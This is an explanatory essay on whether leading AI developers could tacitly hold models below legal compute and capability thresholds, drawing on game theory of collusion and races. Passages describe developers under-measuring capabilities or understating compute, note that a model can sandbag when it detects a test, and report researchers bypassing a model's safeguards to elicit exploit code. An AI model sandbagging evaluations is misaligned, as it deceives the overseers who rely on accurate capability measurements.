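# Could frontier AI developers tacitly cap capabilities below regulatory tripwires?

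## What would a tacit cap be, and what would it sit below?

A tacit capability cap would be a shared limit on the power of AI models that developers keep to without ever agreeing on it. For example, four or five companies might each be able to train a model that would bring them new legal duties, but stop a little short of doing so without promising the others anything. Each holds back because it has seen the others hold back and expects them to continue as long as it does.

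The idea of a tacit cap comes from the economics of concentrated markets, where a few sellers can sometimes keep prices high without meeting or signing a contract. It has some bearing on AI because few companies are at the frontier, and because lawmakers in the EU, California and New York now attach duties to models above a set level. Here, a "tripwire" is any level of computing power, capability or company size at which legal duties or a company's own safety commitments begin.

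### Tacit, explicit and merely parallel

Economists use the term tacit collusion when rivals sustain a restraint by watching and responding to one another's conduct, without an agreement. For example, say two petrol stations face each other across a road and their owners never speak. If they settled on a price by telephone, or exchanged promises in public, they would have an explicit agreement. Instead, the first owner raises the price by five cents, and the second sees the new sign from the till. The second owner could win most of the passing cars by keeping the old price, but only until the first notices and reverses the increase, which might take an hour. So the second owner raises the price too, and it stays up because each expects the other to respond to a cut.

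The same two signs can also result from independent parallel conduct. Suppose the refinery charges both stations more, and both raise their prices that morning. Each owner would have done so even if the station opposite had closed years ago, but a passing driver cannot tell their conduct from collusion.

Whether a cap is tacit depends on whether the firm would do the same thing if it knew its rivals would never respond. A lab that stays under a legal line because the paperwork and delay would cost more than the extra capability would earn is acting independently, even if four other labs have made the same calculation. A lab that would cross the line if it knew the others wouldn't follow is part of a tacit arrangement. The distinction affects how long a cap lasts, because an independent cap can survive a rival crossing the line and a tacit one probably can't.

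"Collusion" is a term from economics and does not imply that the restraint would be bad for anyone else. Not all restraint is tacit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress through legislation and open commitments.

### Who is at the frontier

Three American labs, OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The article puts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft behind them, along with the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok models belong near the top, at least by the computing power used to train them. "Four or five companies" therefore means the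 leading three, xAI, and perhaps one more.

That group is small enough for each member to track the others individually, but its boundary is unclear. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by Gao (高, 2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a closed White House meeting on August 4 attended by more than ten American AI companies. In its account, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Economists use the term "fringe" for producers outside the leading group who take no part in its restraint, and here the fringe includes some of the richest companies in the world.

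### Lines drawn in computing power

Most of the statutory tripwires count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data and N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses to process each token. Training a model with one trillion such parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

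The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

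The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress defines "frontier" in nearly the same way and calls it a moving relative benchmark. A whole industry cannot stay below such a benchmark, because its best model meets it by definition, however modest that model is. A joint cap therefore needs a fixed threshold, which in the Act is 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

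California's compute threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the initial training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). Developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have most of the obligations. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, earlier drafts set the revenue threshold at $100 million and covered some models below the compute threshold.

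Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its transparency reports. If it assesses the risks from using its models internally, it must send the state a summary, normally every three months.

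These duties begin at different times. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26. It owes a transparency report only when it deploys the model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A lab that trained a very large model but never deployed it would still owe the framework and the internal-use summaries, but not the transparency report.

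New York has copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended text, has the same 10^26 line, the same $500 million test and largely the same duties, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's main owners, and it makes them pay the costs of administering the law. The revenue test replaced a definition of "large" based on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, but the law takes effect only on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In early December 2026, its thresholds are therefore public but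 not yet in force.

### Lines the labs draw for themselves

The capability thresholds come mostly from the companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each of several dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" call for tighter security and limits on deployment. In 2025, Anthropic's policy tied stronger protections to higher "AI safety levels".

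These thresholds began as voluntary promises, and SB 53 has given them some legal force. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, say what it will do when a model reaches one, and then do it. But the developer writes this document itself, and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose next model is about to cross one of its own thresholds can therefore hold the model back, accept the safeguards, or change the threshold, though it cannot change the law's own threshold of 10^26 operations.

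Differences between the labs' thresholds also complicate a tacit cap. The thresholds are worded differently and rest on different tests, so two labs that each stop just below their own threshold may stop at quite different levels of capability.

### Gates with no published line

The federal government's tripwire has a public legal basis, but hardly anyone knows its level. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order directing agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before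 the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Officials finished the framework in August. According to Gao, they showed the details only to the companies at the meeting and told them that open-weight models would not be part of this round of testing. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not released the framework. In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, said in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unknown which models the framework covers.

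By then the government had already imposed a binding restriction on Anthropic. On June 9 the company had released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received a directive on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

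The Commerce Department uses such letters fairly often to stop shipments of chip equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* traced the likely authority for this order to a 2018 export control statute and called the order's breadth unprecedented. No interagency review preceded the order, and the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

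The government imposed the controls after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, not because a model had passed a known capability level. The technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, its own and other companies', could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government has published neither the order nor its reasons, so there is no competing account to compare with Anthropic's. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique. Access returned the next day.

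On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported this case alongside Anthropic's. The broad release was approved on July 8. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", which seems a fair description of what happened in June and July, despite the order's disclaimer. But it makes a poor ceiling for a tacit cap, because a lab cannot stop just below a line, or check whether its rivals have, when it doesn't know where the line is. Anthropic complained in the same post that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a broken safeguard.

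### Three ways of staying below

A lab can be under a tripwire in fact, in its shop window, or on paper.

Under a genuine cap, the developer builds nothing above the line. Suppose a lab planned to train a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens of data, which would take about 3 × 10^26 operations. If it cuts the data to 15 trillion tokens, the run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 10^25 below the line for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that California also counts.

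In a release cap, the developer builds and uses stronger models internally but sells only those below the line. The nearest real case is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a handful of organisations access because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version, Fable 5, followed in less than three months. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September Fable 5.1 went on general sale while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners. The case differs from a release cap in that some outsiders did get the stronger model, and Anthropic restricted it because of a danger it had described publicly,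 not because of a statutory threshold.

In a reported cap, the model is above the line but its measured or declared level is below it. Suppose a lab's testers give a model one attempt at each hacking task and none of the tools a real attacker would supply, and it scores just under "High". With ten attempts and the tools, it would have reached "High" easily. If the testers did this on purpose, they were sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming or under-measuring on a capability test. (A model can also sandbag, by holding back when it detects a test, but here the word refers to the developer unless stated otherwise.) A careless test can produce the same score unintentionally, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A lab can also understate its compute, for instance by leaving reinforcement learning out of the total.

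A genuine cap slows the technology itself, a release cap limits what customers can buy, and a reported cap need not slow anything. If five labs all declared models just under a threshold, an observer would want to know which kind of cap this was before feeling reassured.

### What the leaders have already crossed

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but outside estimates leave little doubt that leading models have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, used over 4 × 10^26, which is also well above the American threshold of 10^26. It would be surprising if any leading lab were still under 10^26 at the end of 2026. The leading labs also meet the revenue test, since OpenAI and Anthropic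 each take in billions of dollars a year and Google far more.

Developers have passed the lower capability levels as well. Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. The federal threshold is secret, but the order came weeks after Mythos Preview, and it would be odd if officials had chosen a level that Mythos-class models fall below.

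The leading companies have therefore already passed the published numerical thresholds. Those thresholds could still matter to a smaller developer approaching 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, but a cap there would affect only the fringe of the industry. A leading lab could go back to smaller models, but it would have to give up capabilities it already has, which is much harder than declining to advance. The leaders have yet to reach the upper levels of their own frameworks, which they can rewrite, and a federal threshold whose level they may learn only in confidence. Both are less definite than the published numbers.

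New law could change that. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions in SB 53, so the 10^26 figure may not last (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei went further and proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, with government power to block the ones that fail, but he gave no number for the threshold. If Congress set it below today's models, the leading developers would already be over it. A higher threshold would give them, for the first time, a public limit they hadn't yet reached and a strong financial reason to stay below it.

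## When can rivals hold back without an agreement?

A public limit that suits every lab can still fail, because each lab might earn more by crossing it while the others stay below. Sellers face the same problem with prices. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that a few large sellers would like to act as one monopolist, and argued that the difficulty of policing one another prevents them. A seller that secretly undercuts the common price earns more than one that keeps to it, so the price holds only if the others are likely to notice. If they notice slowly or seldom, Stigler expected the sellers to settle for a price not much above the competitive one, which leaves little to gain by cheating.

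Stigler wrote about firms that had already agreed on a price. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), Friedman studied firms with no agreement. He treated an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, as a "supergame", an endless series of ordinary games between the same players. He argued that the usual idea of a threat makes no sense in a supergame, and proposed "temptation" instead. In his solution, the firms hold back until one defects, meaning it breaks the common restraint to gain an advantage over the others. After that, they all compete permanently, as if each period stood alone. No firm has to promise anything, because each can work out for itself whether defecting would be profitable.

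### The stability condition

The calculation uses three levels of profit. A firm earns C per period while everyone holds back, D in the one period when it defects and the others have not yet responded, and N in every later period, once restraint has collapsed. Normally D is the largest and N the smallest. These letters are unrelated to those in the earlier formula for training compute.

It also needs a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm with a yearly δ of 0.9 values a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents now. If interest were the only reason to prefer money today, that δ would imply an interest rate of about 11 percent.

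A firm that holds back for ever earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A firm that defects now earns

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN,

and collecting the terms in δ gives δ(D − N) ≥ D − C, or

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year under a shared cap. If it released a stronger model alone, it would earn $18 billion for one year, and then $6 billion a year once all the labs were racing. Staying under the cap is worth more to the lab only if its discount factor is above 8/12, or about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.8, staying is worth $50 billion in today's money and defecting is worth $42 billion. With 0.6, staying is worth $25 billion and defecting is worth $27 billion, so the lab defects.

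The result depends heavily on the profit from racing. If the lab expected $9 billion a year from racing instead of $6 billion, the threshold would rise to 0.89, and if it expected $10 billion or more, no amount of patience would make the cap stable. Firms that collude on price usually earn more than they would by competing, because their customers pay more for the same product. A capability cap gives customers a weaker product, so it is profitable only if the labs save more on training runs, safeguards and legal compliance than they lose in sales.

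Rivals can also punish a defector more harshly than by returning to normal competition, for instance with a price war that pushes everyone's profits below N for a while. A harsher punishment lowers the threshold. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, called the severity of credible punishment "the fundamental determinant of the limits of collusion". Abreu found that the best symmetric punishment is a stick followed by a carrot, meaning a short, painful phase for all the firms and then a return to the most profitable restraint that the same punishment can support.

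Punishing a defector also hurts the firms that do the punishing, so they need a reason to follow through. The standard reason, given in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that a firm that fails to punish prolongs the punishment phase and delays the return to cooperation. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that this is always enough. After a defection, the firms might prefer to forgive and start again, and if everyone expects that, the threat of punishment deters less. This problem seems especially relevant to labs that say they fear a race, because they would have to race in order to punish a defector.

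### Four or five firms

The simplest case is a market of n identical firms that sell the same product at the same unit cost, where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a survey for the European Commission's competition department, work through it. If the firms together earn π per period at the high price, each one's share is C = π/n. A defector that undercuts the rest by a cent takes the whole market, so D = π. In the price war that follows, the price falls to cost and N = 0. The condition becomes

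δ ≥ (π − π/n)/π = 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. An additional firm makes restraint harder because a defector has more customers to take from the others and gives up a smaller share of the common profit.

If rivals could respond within a year and the game were sure to continue, a company that discounts next year's profit by 10 percent would easily meet these thresholds, and tacit collusion ought to be common even among five firms. But rivals may need much longer than a year to respond, and the firm may doubt that the game will continue. The "period" in the model is the time rivals need to respond, so if a defector can go unanswered for T years, the condition is δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n, where δ is the yearly discount factor. If there is a chance h each year that the game ends and leaves the firm with nothing, the firm acts as though its discount factor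 were δ(1 − h). For firms with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the limits are as follows.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Longest response time, if the game is sure to continue | Highest yearly chance of the game ending, if rivals respond after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 years | 44% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years | 26% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.7 years | 17% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.1 years | 11% |

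Doubt about whether the game will continue also shortens the time firms have to respond to a defection. With a 10 percent chance each year that the game ends, four firms have to respond within about 1.4 years instead of 2.7, and five firms within just over one year. That time includes noticing the defection, which may be slow when a model is still inside a lab.

For an AI developer, the game could end through bankruptcy, a takeover, a new law that replaces the threshold, or a breakthrough that gives one company a lasting lead. Ivaldi and colleagues model such a breakthrough as an innovation that drives existing firms out of the market, and conclude that the more likely it is, the harder it is to sustain collusion on price. They call collusion on research and development itself "very unlikely", because rivals cannot easily monitor research, its results are uncertain, and it takes a long time.

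Rivals are less likely to hold back when they know when the contest will end. In the final period nobody can punish a defector, so everyone defects. Since the firms can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that people in long but finite games often cooperate anyway. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might cooperate even against their own interest, and so has a reason to maintain a reputation for doing the same. A lab that believed the contest would be over by a particular year might therefore still hold back for a time, though it would have weaker reasons to do so than if the end date were uncertain.

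Regulators have doubted that groups as large as four or five firms can collude tacitly. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) reports that the European Commission rarely found a risk of tacit collusion in its merger decisions, and that it did so mostly in markets with two fairly equal firms. These decisions reflect what a competition authority believes, so they are only indirect evidence of what firms do.

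### Unequal firms and changing markets

Firms are rarely identical, and restraint lasts only if the firm with the most to gain from defecting prefers to hold back. In the simple price model, a firm with a market share of s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. Four labs with equal shares would each need 0.75, but a lab with only 10 percent of the market would need 0.9, because it could win nearly the whole market by defecting and would lose little in the price war that followed.

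A firm with lower costs is also a problem, because it gains more by undercutting its rival and can still profit in a price war. Suppose customers will pay up to $10, and one of two firms can make the product for $4 and the other for $5. If they split the market at $10, the lower-cost firm earns $3 for every unit the two firms sell between them. It would earn almost $6 by undercutting its rival, and about $1 in a price war, because it can sell at just under its rival's cost. Its threshold is therefore (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6, against 0.5 for its rival. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the firms can narrow the gap by letting the lower-cost firm have more of the market. In this example, a share of about 55 percent brings both thresholds to roughly 0.55.

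A better product has the same effect as a lower cost, so the lab with the best model has the least to fear from a race. The usual remedy is to give that lab a larger market share, but a shared cap would probably shrink its share by holding its model down to the level of the others.

Growth makes restraint easier in the model because it makes future profits larger compared with today's. A firm with discount factor δ in a market growing at rate g acts as though its discount factor were δ(1 + g). At 50 percent growth a year, four identical firms would need a discount factor of only 0.5 to sustain restraint. This holds only while the number of firms stays the same, and fast growth tends to attract new ones. The growth also must not depend on whether the firms hold back. AI companies' sales grow partly because their models improve, so a cap would slow the growth that makes restraint easier.

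A boom has the opposite effect from steady growth because current profits are large compared with future ones. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) showed that the temptation to defect rises with current demand, while the punishment depends on average future demand. If demand in a two-firm market is temporarily 50 percent above average, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Firms that cannot meet it can still show restraint by lowering the common price until defecting is no longer profitable, then raising it again when demand falls.

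The evidence for this is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cited price wars that broke out when demand was high, among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it did find that prices in industries with high profit margins were more likely than prices elsewhere to move against the business cycle, as the theory predicts.

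Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. Such firms cannot lower their prices slightly in a boom, so when demand is high enough they stop holding back altogether. A legal threshold puts labs in much the same position, because they cannot move a statutory line of 10^26 operations the way petrol stations can take a cent off the price. A cap at such a line would be most fragile when a stronger model was suddenly worth far more than usual, for example because a government had invited bids for a very large contract.

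Firms that meet in several markets have more ways to punish one another. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which this helps them collude. Meeting in several markets adds little if the markets are identical and the same equally matched firms compete in each, because a firm that defects can do so everywhere at once. Neubauer (1999), summarizing their argument, explains that it helps when the firms or the markets differ, because a firm can weigh temptations and punishments across all its markets. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms have one market to themselves and share another with a third firm. In the three-firm market alone, restraint would require a discount factor of 0.67. Across both markets, 0.6 is enough, because the two firms have more than enough reason to hold back in the first. OpenAI, Anthropic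 and Google compete in chatbots, coding tools and services for businesses, so if one lab broke a capability cap, the others could start a price war in coding tools as well as release a rival model.

### Many stable outcomes

Suppose that five labs comfortably satisfy the condition. They could sustain a cap at 10^26 operations, but they could also sustain one at 10^27, or one that let a single lab go further than the rest, as long as each lab still earned more than in a race. The general result is called the folk theorem, and Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strong version of it. If players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be stable as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. With more than two players, the proof needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

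Racing is also stable, however patient the labs are, because a lab that expects the others to race does best by racing too. Meeting the stability condition therefore means that a cap could last once it existed, but gives no reason to expect one to arise. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same point about prices, and conclude that theory alone cannot establish whether firms in a particular industry are colluding.

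Labs that could negotiate might pick one of the stable outcomes, but labs that don't talk need something in the situation that leads them all to the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this a focal point, meaning a conspicuous value such as a round number or a legal limit. He asked 41 people to name an amount of money, which they would all receive if they all named the same one. Twelve chose $1,000,000, and all but three chose a power of ten. The sample was informal, and later experiments and markets provide better evidence.

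A threshold of 10^26 operations is also a power of ten, but its main advantage is that a legislature has published it. In another of Schelling's games, two players win prizes only if they pick the same letter. He imagined a sign on the wall telling them to choose R whenever they are in doubt. The sign works if each player can see it and knows that the other can too, even if R is not the fairest or most profitable letter. A statute could coordinate AI developers in the same way, even though California's legislators chose 10^26 as the point where duties begin, not as a cap.

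Schelling also explained why small departures from a focal point are dangerous. A negotiator who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can refuse to go further because 50 is a conspicuous place to stop, but one who retreats to 49 will seem ready to keep going. Similarly, if a lab trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, its rivals would have no particular reason to expect it to stop before 1.5 × 10^26 or 2 × 10^26.

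Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other in battle in the Second World War, and he doubted that they could have settled on "some gas" without discussing how much, where and against whom. Computing power is a matter of degree, and nobody could tell from a model's behaviour whether its training had used slightly more or slightly less than 10^26 operations. The law makes this number different in kind, because a developer that crosses it takes on new duties. The number would be a weaker focal point if the legislature kept changing it or if those duties came to seem trivial.

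Having several candidate focal points is also a problem. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to find each other, most went to the house. With one crossroads and many houses, they went to the crossroads. Developers have two compute thresholds that the leading labs have already passed, several company frameworks, and a classified federal benchmark that most developers cannot see. A single public number above today's models would be a much better focal point than any of these.

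One firm can also lead and wait for the others to follow. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all understand that rivals will match a price increase, but not which firm should go first or how high the price should go. The price rises, but stays below the best price the firms could have sustained with a full mutual understanding. A tacit cap would probably also restrain the labs less than one they had worked out together.

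### Conditions for a tacit cap

Ivaldi and colleagues put entry barriers, frequent interaction and the pace of innovation first among the factors they review, because any one of them can be enough to make tacit collusion unlikely. The number of firms and the similarity between them come next, followed by transparency and the state of demand. They warn against simply ticking the factors off, since some depend on others. For a capability cap, with the need for a focal point added, the conditions are roughly these:

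- Companies outside the group cannot soon build what the labs inside it are holding back.
- The labs can respond to a defection within a year or two, and sooner if they doubt that the game will last.
- No lab expects a breakthrough, its own or a rival's, to settle the contest for good.
- There are no more than four or five labs, and both the strongest and the weakest would rather keep the cap than break it.
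- Each lab earns more under the cap than it would in the race that followed a collapse.
- Each lab can tell whether the others are keeping to the limit.
- There is one conspicuous limit, above the level that the leaders have already reached, and all the labs read it in the same way.
- The cap can survive a period in which a stronger model would be unusually profitable.

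## Why is progress harder to restrain than price?

Retaliation can hold prices up because it quickly wipes out what a defector gained. If a petrol station undercuts its neighbour, the neighbour can match the cut, and the station is soon selling to its usual customers for less. A lab that breaks a capability cap keeps its stronger model whatever its rivals do. They can only build one as good, which may take months, and the defector can use that time to sign up customers and work on the next model.

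A firm that breaks a shared restraint on progress may keep its lead permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each advance at any speed up to the same maximum. If one breaks the restraint, the other can respond by advancing at full speed, which stops the gap from growing but doesn't shrink it. Suppose both have been moving at half speed, and one secretly moves at full speed for six months. By the time the other finds out, it is three months of full-speed work behind, and it stays there. Real laggards often catch up by copying ideas or hiring staff, so a permanent lead is an extreme case. The simplest models of tacit collusion assume something close to the opposite extreme, where rivals match a price cut at once.

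### A lead that might last

An example with made-up numbers shows what this does to the stability condition. Four labs each earn 10 a period while they all hold back. A defector earns 15 in the period when it breaks the cap. After that all four race. With probability q the defector keeps its lead for good and earns 40 a period, as much as the four labs together earned before. Otherwise it loses the lead and earns nothing. Holding back is at least as good as defecting when

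10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 40qδ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 5/(15 − 40q).

If q is zero, the race wipes out the defector's gains as surely as a price war would, and a discount factor of 0.33 is enough to sustain restraint. The required discount factor rises to 0.45 at q = 0.1 and 0.71 at q = 0.2. At q = 0.25 it reaches 1, so restraint can't be sustained however patient the lab is.

A one-in-four chance of earning 40 a period is worth 10 a period on average, the same as the lab earned under the cap. On average, then, the lab loses nothing when the cap collapses, and it gains the extra 5 at the start by breaking it. Four equal labs racing for the whole market would each have a one-in-four chance of winning, and a lab that starts with a lead should expect better odds.

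The example leaves out the cost of the race. If heavier spending on training and lower prices cut the winner's profit to 25 a period, a lab with a one-in-four chance of winning would hold back at a discount factor of 0.57. So the threat of a race still deters labs to some extent when racing is expensive for everyone, including the winner.

### Races with and without a finish

Economists have modelled research races for decades, often as races for a patent (reviewed in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In early models, each firm makes a single investment choice. In later ones, firms watch and respond to one another's progress, which lets economists study how one firm pre-empts another, how a laggard leapfrogs the leader, and when a laggard gives up.

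Tacit restraint is hard to sustain in a race for a single patent because the race ends when one firm wins, leaving no later chance to punish it. In a perpetual race, firms go on developing and earning indefinitely, so they can still threaten one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a perpetual race between two firms in which going too fast could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They show that the firms can sustain permanent restraint by threatening to race forever after any breach, provided that each earns more from joint restraint than from joint racing. If the danger is very high, the threat is no longer credible because neither firm would want to carry it out. If the danger is low and the firms are impatient enough, they race in every equilibrium.

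Much therefore depends on whether the labs think the first company to reach some level of AI will win their race for good.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race that ends when one of several teams builds the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winning AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

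Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. In equilibrium, n teams each choose a safety level of μ/n, or 1 if that is lower, where μ is how much capability matters to the result relative to cutting corners. With μ = 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. The risk falls if the teams mind losing less or if μ is higher.

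In this model, the chance of disaster with two teams rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know one another's capabilities. The leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second allows, and that lead is often small. In markets, by contrast, firms find it easier to hold back from competing when they can see one another's conduct. The difference is that each team in the model chooses only once, so it can use the information to decide how much care to take but cannot respond to what the other team does.

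In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the desire to be first speeds up a race. The paper models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. When they race, the period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the useful result is the gap between racing and the common rule.

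Gan sets the value of a head start at whatever level would make the labs race that fast. On that basis, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A voluntary pledge to move at the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up. The labs in Gan's model choose once and cannot punish one another, so the model describes the temptation that a tacit cap would have to overcome but doesn't rule out such a cap.

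The number of labs also matters. In Gan's main calculation, two racing labs take about 28 months, while four or five take less than 15. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race for artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

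### When the defector can be hurt too

The risk of accidents can make restraint stable again. If a defector among the four labs also bears an expected accident cost of 3 a period from the moment it breaks the cap, it earns 12 in the first period and an average of 40q − 3 a period afterwards. At q = 0.25, restraint now holds for any discount factor of at least 0.4, whereas before it failed at every discount factor. For a lab with a discount factor of 0.8, holding back is worth 50 in total, and the accident cost lowers the value of defecting from 55 to 40.

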